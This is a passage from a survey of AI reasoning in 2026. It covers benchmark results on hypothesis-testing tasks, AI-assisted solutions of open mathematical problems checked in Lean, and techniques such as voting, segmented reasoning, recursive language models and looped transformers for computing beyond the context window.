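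Lorup accepted a level only if a scripted solver that tracks every hypothesis that fits the evidence succeeded at least 75% of the time. The best strategy that skipped the reasoning could succeed at most 25% of the time. The next table shows results on the harder levels. Some pose a single question, while others are campaigns in which the model must correctly answer every question in a series about the same system.

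| Task | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort | Scripted solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37 of 42 | 29 of 42 | 38 of 42 |
| Three-stage campaigns | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Five-stage campaigns | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Campaigns of eight or more stages | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well as the solver except on the longest campaigns. It did even worse when Lorup made the campaigns longer. In one with 16 linked laws, it failed all eight attempts, while the solver succeeded in six. In another, with 20 batches of possibly counterfeit coins, it succeeded in one of eight attempts, while the solver succeeded in all eight.

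In these long campaigns, the model can no longer see older results and has only a small notebook. Lorup examined 32 failures and found that GPT-6.1 Sol had used its whole budget in all of them, often by repeating work to recover facts it had lost. In 29 of them, it had not filled the notebook. Each decision was a separate request to the model, so the scores depend on what the model chose to write down, as in ARC Prize's Standard harness. Software that preserved more of the record might raise the scores.

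GPT-6.1 Sol also had trouble with one kind of single question, in which it had to identify a hidden rule about groups of three numbers by proposing groups and learning whether each one fit. At the hardest level, it succeeded in 4 of 16 attempts and the scripted solver in 14. Choosing the right experiments is essential for these problems. On the easier levels, running every permitted experiment in a fixed order solved at most 28% of them, even when the solver interpreted the results.

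Most of Lorup's tasks do not require a new scientific idea. Many hide a fault in a circuit or the settings of a chemical reaction, and the possible kinds of answer are known in advance. When Lorup added more hidden structure to some single questions, GPT-6.1 Sol still solved seven or eight out of eight, sometimes by writing a program that searched all the possibilities. Einstein had no list of possibilities, and Albert's worlds come closer to his situation because the model has to work out what kind of rule to look for.

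## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

An open mathematical problem has no known answer, unlike a simulated world, whose designers know its hidden laws. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found when its training ended. Most of the famous problems are decades older than the first language models, and AI systems solved many of them during 2026. In December, OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as NEWSru.co.il's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении четырехмерного аналога гипотезы Пуанкаре с помощью ИИ* (2026) reports.

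### A solution that anyone can check

One of the shortest solutions concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. A polynomial map moves each point of a space to a new position, whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches a tiny region around that point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points end up in the same place.

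In July 2026 the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested looking for a counterexample. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, gave the task to the company's model Claude Fable. According to 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), the model found a map that sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R). With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the new coordinates are

P = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

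R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so the conjecture is false. A reader can confirm this with a few minutes of algebra.

A model that solves an open problem cannot have memorised the solution, but it may have memorised ideas used in it. A current model was probably trained on most of the published partial results and many accounts of failed attempts. A list of solved problems also does not show how many others a model tried and failed to solve.

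### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematicians increasingly check long arguments with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A program called the kernel rejects a proof unless every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. A shared library called Mathlib contains definitions and theorems already written in Lean. Translating a paper into Lean used to be slow, but *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides a basic set of prompts with which a language model can translate most self-contained papers of up to 150 pages.

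Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to interpret such checks in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). When AI has written the code, he recommends checking that the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, that the code compiles, that it proves that theorem, and that the proof does not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers had reported such a bug in August. Buzzard was writing about 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October. About 45% of them came with Lean code, but in many cases nobody had yet systematically run these tests. A sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

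People still have to read the formal statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting 20 from 6 gives 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with a condition that used this subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then counted as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, which was valid for the altered condition but did not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

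### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. A cube is a three-dimensional polytope, and its six square sides are its facets. Now imagine walking from one corner of a polytope to another along the edges. The diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a polytope with n facets in d dimensions has a diameter of at most

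n − d

For the cube, this gives a limit of 6 − 3 = 3. The corners of a cube have coordinates from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and each edge changes one coordinate, so the shortest walk between opposite corners takes three edges. A dodecahedron has 12 facets, which gives a limit of 9, but its diameter is 5.

The question comes from linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under limits on labour, materials and other things. The permitted choices form a polyhedron, and if there is a best choice, one of the corners is usually a best choice. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, moves along the edges from corner to corner, so it needs at least as many steps as the shortest route to the best corner.

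Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's original conjecture in 2010. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the diameter of Santos's example was 1.05 times the conjectured limit. Mathematicians can build larger examples by multiplying polytopes together, as a cube is the product of three line segments. However, the facet counts, dimensions and diameters of the parts add up, so products of Santos's example with itself never exceed the limit by more than 5%.

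The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was the weaker claim that some polynomial in n and d, perhaps with a high power such as n¹⁰, limits the diameter of every polytope. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still called this the central open problem in the area. Huiberts, who works on linear programming, recalls that experts disagreed about the answer and that most would not have bet either way.

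A counterexample to the conjecture has to be an infinite family of polytopes whose diameters eventually outgrow every fixed power of n, because a large enough polynomial exceeds the diameter of any single polytope. For example, n^(log₂ n) exceeds n¹⁰ once n is greater than 2¹⁰, and it eventually exceeds every other fixed power too. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a construction of polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. Kalai (2026) states the theorem in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* for d-dimensional polytopes with 2d facets, the same number as a d-dimensional cube. Hirsch's original limit on the diameter of these polytopes is only d.

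The polytopes also remain hard to cross when shortcuts are allowed. On a cube, a walker who may jump across a square face in one step can reach the opposite corner in two steps instead of three. In OpenAI's construction, the length of the shortest routes still grows faster than any polynomial when a step may cross faces of far more than two dimensions, as long as the dimension of those faces grows more slowly than every positive power of n. The long distances must therefore come from the overall arrangement of the faces, not from small detours that a jump could avoid.

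The polytopes in the construction are too large to check by listing their corners. Huiberts reports, using a figure from a chatbot, that the smallest has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. The result's correctness therefore depends entirely on the proof. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Lean certificates cover the refutation and the main bounds. Huiberts accepted the result because of the certificate, without reading the argument.

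OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model, how much computation it used or how much its researchers guided the work, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. Mathematicians supplied the question and decades of theory. The model was probably also trained on the public record of attempts from Polymath3, an online collaboration on the problem that Kalai ran in 2010.

On the same day, OpenAI published a linear programming algorithm that takes at most a polynomial number of arithmetic steps in the size of the problem, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. The two results are compatible because an algorithm does not have to move along the edges of the feasible region.

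### Waves, quantum fields and fluids

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October. They formalised the proof in Lean the next day, as the company describes in its October post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians posed both problems and settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya in 2025.

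Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, produced by its models, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An outside committee that included Douglas and Gross accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the extensive earlier human work on which the proof was built.

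The human contribution is easier to trace in the work on fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September. In the same week, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, proved blow-up for several related equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

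The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that Alpöge and Buckmaster had extended a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. That flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and the process repeats at a smaller scale. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a less smooth force than Alpöge and Buckmaster did.

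In November Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. They computed an approximate solution that repeats at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls this one of the expected paths to the result, so the strategy came from people and AI helped to carry it out.

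OpenAI's own solution shows why a checked proof may not show how a model reasons. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right, but the written version may not contain the idea that makes the Lean proof work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. If true, the conjecture puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the conjecture implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

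Claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released one, developed with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained the formal statement, which experts had vetted, so a mismatch like the one in Karazoupis's experiment is very unlikely. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

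Errors can compound over a proof this long. If a model had to write 17 million lines without a checker and could never correct a mistake, it would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of success. With Lean, a model can try a step, read the error message and try again, so a mistake delays the proof but does not ruin it.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the work, which credits both him and Claude with a substantial part. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov that settles an easier version of the hypothesis for systems called function fields. Stepanov's argument counts how many times over a function is zero at the same point. Doing the same with whole numbers would require something like differentiating them, which has no obvious meaning.

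Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the full problem. This led them to theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one of the repeated zeros. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. The only account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He writes that the suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

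This result is especially strong evidence because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035.

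### New ideas or known techniques?

These results could mean that models now have ideas that go beyond their training data, or that they recombine known techniques in a very large search, guided by training on problems with checkable answers. Every proof in Lean applies the same few rules of inference, so at that level all mathematics is recombination, including the work of people. The disagreement must therefore be about whether larger pieces, such as methods, constructions and definitions, are new.

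If a proof is built from known techniques, specialists should recognise its steps, each used much as it was in earlier papers. If it contains a new idea, they should find a step that they cannot trace to earlier work, and other people should later be able to use that step on different problems. A more direct test would be to remove all papers on a particular technique from a model's training data and see whether the model reinvents it.

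Some results plainly recombine existing ideas. Hofscheier, Kurylenko and Nill (2026), in *A very ample lattice polytope with a non-unimodal h\*-vector*, answered an open question about polytopes whose corners have whole-number coordinates, using an example found by ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. The example was the product of a polytope with itself, and both the polytope and the operation were already in the literature. The November proof for fluids also fits this description, since it followed a route that experts expected to work.

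The Riemann proof is harder to classify as either a recombination of known methods or something new. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument are both old, and Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory to other fields. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A system trained on almost everything written would be good at recombination on this scale. But Alpöge describes one of the two starting ideas as new and shocking, and a chain of lifts that gets longer with the size of the problem seems to be a new use of an old tool. Specialists can judge this better once someone has extracted a readable argument from the code, which is all Alpöge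 released because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The question is open for the Hirsch disproof. By the end of November no mathematician had publicly checked the construction by hand, and Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar to study it. The undisclosed amount of computation also matters, as it does in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. If the model succeeded in one of a million attempts, the search deserves much of the credit. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months. However, a single prompt can start a large hidden search.

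Recombining known techniques on this scale is still out-of-distribution generalisation. Sun and colleagues' 2025 model could hardly combine two mathematical skills it had practised separately, whereas these proofs combine many techniques in ways that no training text did. The results are weaker evidence that models can form new concepts. They also do little to answer Zahavy's argument about abduction, because people had already stated the conjectures.

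Several mathematicians care more about whether people can learn the ideas than about where they came from. Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI solution to the fluid problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer has little practical use, and much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is "solving" mathematics as many people believe it solved chess, and quote Buckmaster, who compared the moment to Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue. Nuccio is more hopeful about Lean. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that writing mathematics in formal language both deepens and records people's understanding. That benefit is less obvious when a machine writes the formal version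 and nobody has read its 17 million lines.

### Fields without a checker

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A checker provides reliable rewards for any number of attempts during training and catches mistakes during use. Most fields have no comparable checker. An experiment can refute a scientific theory but may take months, and historians or lawyers often have no agreed test.

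Software is an intermediate case, because a program can be proved correct if someone first states what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated part of Anthropic's own code into Lean and produced 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Their company sells help with this, but Karazoupis's false Goldbach proof illustrates the same point.

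There is some evidence that the ability does not depend on having a checker. More than half of OpenAI's October papers came without Lean code, and by mid-November Buzzard knew of only three retractions among them. However, few people can have read hundreds of new papers so quickly, so there may be errors that nobody has found yet. Undiscovered errors also make success difficult to measure in fields without a checker.

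In mathematics too, no program can determine which conjectures are worth proving or which definitions will be useful. People chose all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026.

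## Reasoning past the context window

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, far more than fit into any model's context window, so a model can only work on it in pieces. A long chain of thought eventually reaches the same limit, and it causes problems well before then. Attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, so writing n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work. The software also has to store intermediate values for every token. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, the values for a million tokens fill the memory of an H100, a widely used AI chip. Earlier mistakes also stay in the context, and Sinha and colleagues found that they make new ones more likely.

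One remedy is to keep each piece of work short and carry forward only what the next piece needs.

### A million moves, one at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

MAKER sends the model a separate request for each move. The request contains the rules, the current position, the previous move (but no earlier ones) and the non-recursive procedure, which alternates between moving the smallest disc and making the only other legal move. The model replies with one move and the new position, which the software copies into the next request.

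Other researchers had also asked models for a few moves at a time, and the models still began to fail at about eight discs or got stuck in loops. MAKER's requests are easier because they include the procedure, and the previous move determines which half of it applies. This probably explains much of the difference in results. As Meyerson and colleagues added discs, the error rate per move stayed about the same.

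They used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model without hidden reasoning, which made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves. At that rate, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times, until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

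pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the whole tower. With k = 2, the chance is only 35%.

Each additional vote in the margin makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a margin only one vote larger. The required margin k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s · ln s. Asking for more moves per request is much less efficient, because two long answers count as the same vote only if every move matches. At 99% accuracy per move, requesting 1,000 moves at a time would raise the expected cost more than 10,000-fold.

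Voting works only if separate attempts at the same move rarely produce the same mistake. MAKER discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, then asks the model again. About one in ten of the answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But discarding both long and wrongly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 votes, because some answers mistook the bottom disc on a peg for the top one.

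*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that MAKER's result fits the paper's theory, in which splitting a task and cross-checking the parts keeps errors near zero. It adds that the match is only structural, because the theory assumes deterministic checks while MAKER relies on random samples.

### Who splits up the task?

One objection is that people did the hard part by supplying the procedure and deciding what counted as a step, so each request only required the model to apply a two-line rule. *LEAD*, which also tests one-move requests on the tower and on Checker Jumping, likewise puts the best strategy in the prompt. MAKER's success therefore shows that a system can execute steps reliably, but not that a model can find them.

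Meyerson and colleagues reply that they set out to test execution separately from insight, and that models asked to solve the tower without a procedure most often suggest the same one. They also tried automatic decomposition on multiplication. The model proposes ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, then votes on the proposals over several more calls. The system splits the parts again, to a fixed depth, then solves the smallest ones and votes on each result. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers.

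This partly answers the objection, since nobody told the system how to multiply, although people designed the scheme for splitting and voting. But six-digit multiplication takes far fewer than a million steps. Voting is also harder when correct answers can be worded differently, as plans usually can, and Meyerson and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Fixed-size segments

In the Tower of Hanoi, everyone knows what the next step needs: the position of the discs and the previous move. In most problems, the model has to decide this for itself. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model to do so with a method called Delethink:

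1. The model reads the question and writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. If it has not finished, the software deletes everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000.
3. The model continues from this shortened text for up to 4,000 more tokens.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model answers or reaches the maximum number of segments.

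Five segments allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, so the model has to learn to put the information it will need later near the end of each segment. The researchers call this Markovian thinking, after the mathematical term for a process whose future depends only on its present state.

With Delethink, reasoning for ten times as many tokens takes ten times as much attention computation instead of a hundred times. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write an average of about 96,000 tokens would take one H100 7 months with Delethink and 27 months without it. Below about 32,000 tokens, Delethink can be slower, partly because the model processes the carried-over text twice.

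On competition mathematics, the Delethink model, which was trained in segments, did at least as well as an ordinary model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. The difference grew when both could write more than they had in training. The ordinary model stopped improving near its training limit, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. It needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some examination problems.

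Larger models could already work this way without special training. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B scored almost as well when reasoning in 16,000-token segments as with their full reasoning in context, so they evidently needed little of their older text on these problems. Crosswords are harder for the method because the model has to keep track of every word it has filled in, and it loses any deleted word it hasn't copied forward.

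A related method, InftyThink, has the model write a summary after each segment and continue from that summary alone. In the original version, the model learned a fixed style of summary from prepared examples. *InftyThink+* (2026) replaced this with reinforcement learning.

### Long computations with little memory

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) work out what summaries add in theory. They distinguish the time a computation takes, t steps, from the space it needs, s cells of memory. The time can far exceed the space, because a machine with s bits of memory has 2ˢ possible states and so can run for up to 2ˢ steps without repeating one.

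A transformer can provably simulate any Turing machine within a chosen limit on time or space. In the version that uses summaries, each segment ends with a complete record of the machine's memory and current state. The table shows how the requirements grow.

| | Ordinary chain of thought | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens written | t | t |
| Longest text in view | t | s |
| Number of layers | log t | log s |

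The model must write summaries often enough to keep the segments from becoming too long, but not so often that it uses most of its tokens on them. Earlier theorems about chain of thought assumed that the model could read back everything it had written. With summaries, it only needs enough context to hold the computation's memory.

The theorem does not show that training would find such a model, so Brösamle and Eckstein used Sudoku to test whether it would. They trained small transformers to imitate a program that picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, tries one of those digits, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The summarised version wrote a summary about every 512 tokens, listing the given digits and the guesses still in force.

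Six layers were enough for the model with summaries, but an ordinary model of the same size, trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, did badly even on solutions well below that length. Adding two layers fixed this, as the theory suggested, while storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference.

A larger model that used summaries was then trained only on puzzles whose full solutions took at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest. Each of those 100 required between one million and nine million tokens, or about 240 to 2,200 times the longest solution in training. If a single error ruins a solution and errors are independent, the model made at most about one error per 12 million tokens.

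### Why this is easier than ordinary length generalisation

A transformer that adds longer numbers than it saw in training must handle unfamiliar positions and spread its attention over more digits. Neither problem arises for the Sudoku model, because every puzzle has 81 cells. A hard puzzle takes thousands more segments, but each is about as long as those in training. Brösamle and Eckstein call this constant-space generalisation. It would not cover a 256-cell Sudoku or the addition of longer numbers, because the record grows with the size of the problem.

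Short contexts also hide misleading patterns from a model. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two models learned from the same worked solutions. One kept the whole chain of steps in its context, while the other opened a fresh context for each inner expression and passed back only the answer.

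Both models were almost perfect at the training lengths. On solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the longest in training, the model with fresh contexts was right 99.3% of the time and the other model was right 24.5% of the time. On solutions more than five times as long, they scored 76.4% and 9.7%. At that length, some of the fresh contexts were themselves longer than any in training.

Yang and colleagues tested what the second model had learned by planting a shortcut in one set of training examples, where a number deep inside the chain always equalled the final answer. When they broke this link in the test, the model with everything in its context copied the number 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The model with fresh contexts was right 87.3% of the time, because the number was not in its context when it gave its answer. The comparison does not test whether a model can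 divide up a problem, because the training examples marked where each subproblem began and ended.

### Context compaction

The most popular general method for handling long conversations is context compaction. Each time the conversation reaches a set length, a model summarises it and the summary replaces the older text. GPT-6 Astra achieved its best score on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that uses compaction.

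A summary of a Sudoku puzzle contains everything the solver needs, but a summary of an ordinary conversation leaves out details, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) argues that compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, therefore suits tasks where some early details can safely be forgotten, and fails when the answer depends on nearly every line.

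### Models that call themselves

Their alternative, the recursive language model, keeps the original text outside the context window and lets the model work on it through code:

1. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model the length of the text, how it begins and how to read parts of it.
2. The model writes code that can search the text, cut it up and send any piece to another copy of a language model with a question. The code can do this inside a loop, thousands of times if necessary.
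3. The software runs the code, keeps the results as variables and shows the model only the beginning of whatever the code prints.
4. The model writes more code until it stores a final answer, which can be longer than its context window.

*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already let a model in one code session start another for a subtask. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab applied the idea to very long inputs and tested it with GPT-5, whose context window holds 272,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 on three tasks: answering questions from 1,000 documents, classifying the lines of a text and drawing conclusions from the totals, and finding all pairs of lines that meet some condition.

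| Method | Documents (6–11 million tokens) | Lines (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Code without calls to a model | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the documents task because the documents did not fit into its context window. The text for the pairs task fitted easily, but 1,000 lines make about 500,000 pairs, so the difficulty was the amount of work. Compaction did well on the documents task, where the answer depended on only a few documents, but hardly helped on the other tasks. It used the smaller GPT-5-nano to write summaries to save money, which may have lowered its scores. On the documents task, the recursive model with one level of calls cost $0.99 per question on average, less than the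 estimated cost of having GPT-5-mini read everything once.

The method's success depends on how well the model divides the task. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and adding levels of calls lowered its score on some tasks. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model and 65.6% when the researchers added hints on how to split the problems. Without the hints, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The objection to MAKER therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because the model often found a useful division by itself.

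Training can improve this skill. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained Qwen3-30B as a recursive model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Its performance on the long versions rose along with its performance in training, while the same model without the code session improved less. They attribute this to each call receiving a familiar kind of input, even when the long task as a whole is out of distribution. They call this property "locally in-distribution".

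The skill transferred poorly to harder tasks that required other ways of dividing the work. Training on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. The model reached 58.5 after imitating solutions to artificial tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had designed, with a suitable division for each type of test. In another experiment, the trained model had to solve four tasks in a row and did so 55.2% of the time. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the success rate to 47.2%, but training the model to do this raised the rate to 77.5%.

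### Leaving repetition to the computer

When a program can state every step exactly, the model can write the program instead of carrying out the steps itself. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is the same length for 3 discs as for 20. If it is 100 tokens long and the model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, the program is correct about 90% of the time, however many moves it makes. The model can also test it on a small tower first and correct any mistakes. MAKER, by comparison, needed about three million requests to a model.

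Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab saw models learn this approach in training. When asked about the connections in a network, the models that could run code wrote short programs that worked just as well on much larger networks.

Classifying lines of text is different, because no simple program can reliably identify what kind of answer a question asks for. When Qwen3-Coder could run code but not call a model, it resorted to searching for keywords. GPT-5 scored 36 on this task with code alone, worse than with no code. With model calls inside the loop it scored 56, because the computer kept track of the lines and the totals while the model classified each line. Classification errors still affect the answer, even if the loop runs perfectly.

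## Networks that repeat the same layers

A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before predicting a token. This lets it compute for longer without writing intermediate text or adding parameters. The loops in a recursive language model, by contrast, run in ordinary software outside the network.

### The update rule

Let e be the list of numbers that represents the input, h(t) the internal state after t loops, and B the block of shared layers. A common version starts with h(0) = 0 and repeats

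h(t+1) = B(h(t) + e)

After the last loop, an output layer turns the state into a prediction. A block of three layers that runs 20 times performs 60 layers of sequential computation but has the parameters of only three.

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped one can run for longer on a harder problem, even after training. If the block has learned one step of a procedure, such as passing a carry to the next column, more loops perform more steps. The theorems about a fixed number of layers don't apply if the number of loops grows with the size of the problem.

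Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* why sharing layers also helps a model combine facts. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" in a single token, a transformer finds the performer, John Lennon, in its lower layers and Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono, in its upper layers. If training stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the lower layers, the upper layers cannot retrieve it. A looped model gets another chance to retrieve it because its next pass goes through the same layers.

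Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. During training, 5% of the facts appeared on their own but never in a two-step question. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers never learned to combine these facts. A four-layer block that ran four times learned to do so after about 2,000 passes through the training data, long after it had memorised the training questions.

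### From Universal Transformers to language models

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues proposed the first looped transformer, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), it combined shared layers with a mechanism that set the number of repetitions for each input. In 2021 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained other kinds of recurrent networks on small problems, including mazes. These networks could solve larger problems by running for more steps.

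Running for too many steps could also ruin a correct answer, which Arpit Bansal and colleagues called overthinking in 2022. They found that a network avoided this only if it received the original input again at every step (recounted in Labovich, *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, 2026). The "+ e" in the update rule has the same purpose.

In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues applied the idea to Huginn, a general language model with 3.5 billion parameters. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), Huginn has ordinary layers at the beginning and end, with a block of four shared layers between them. The number of loops varied at random during training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, accuracy rose from 58.5% with 8 loops to 64.7% with 16, but only to 65.2% with 32. That last doubling cut the model's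 speed from 380 to 201 tokens per second. Labovich notes that performance levelled off beyond the number of loops used in training.

### Small networks for puzzles

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters. It reads a whole puzzle at once and repeatedly revises a complete answer. The faster of its two looping blocks updates several times for each update of the slower one. The slower block is supposed to plan while the faster one works out details.

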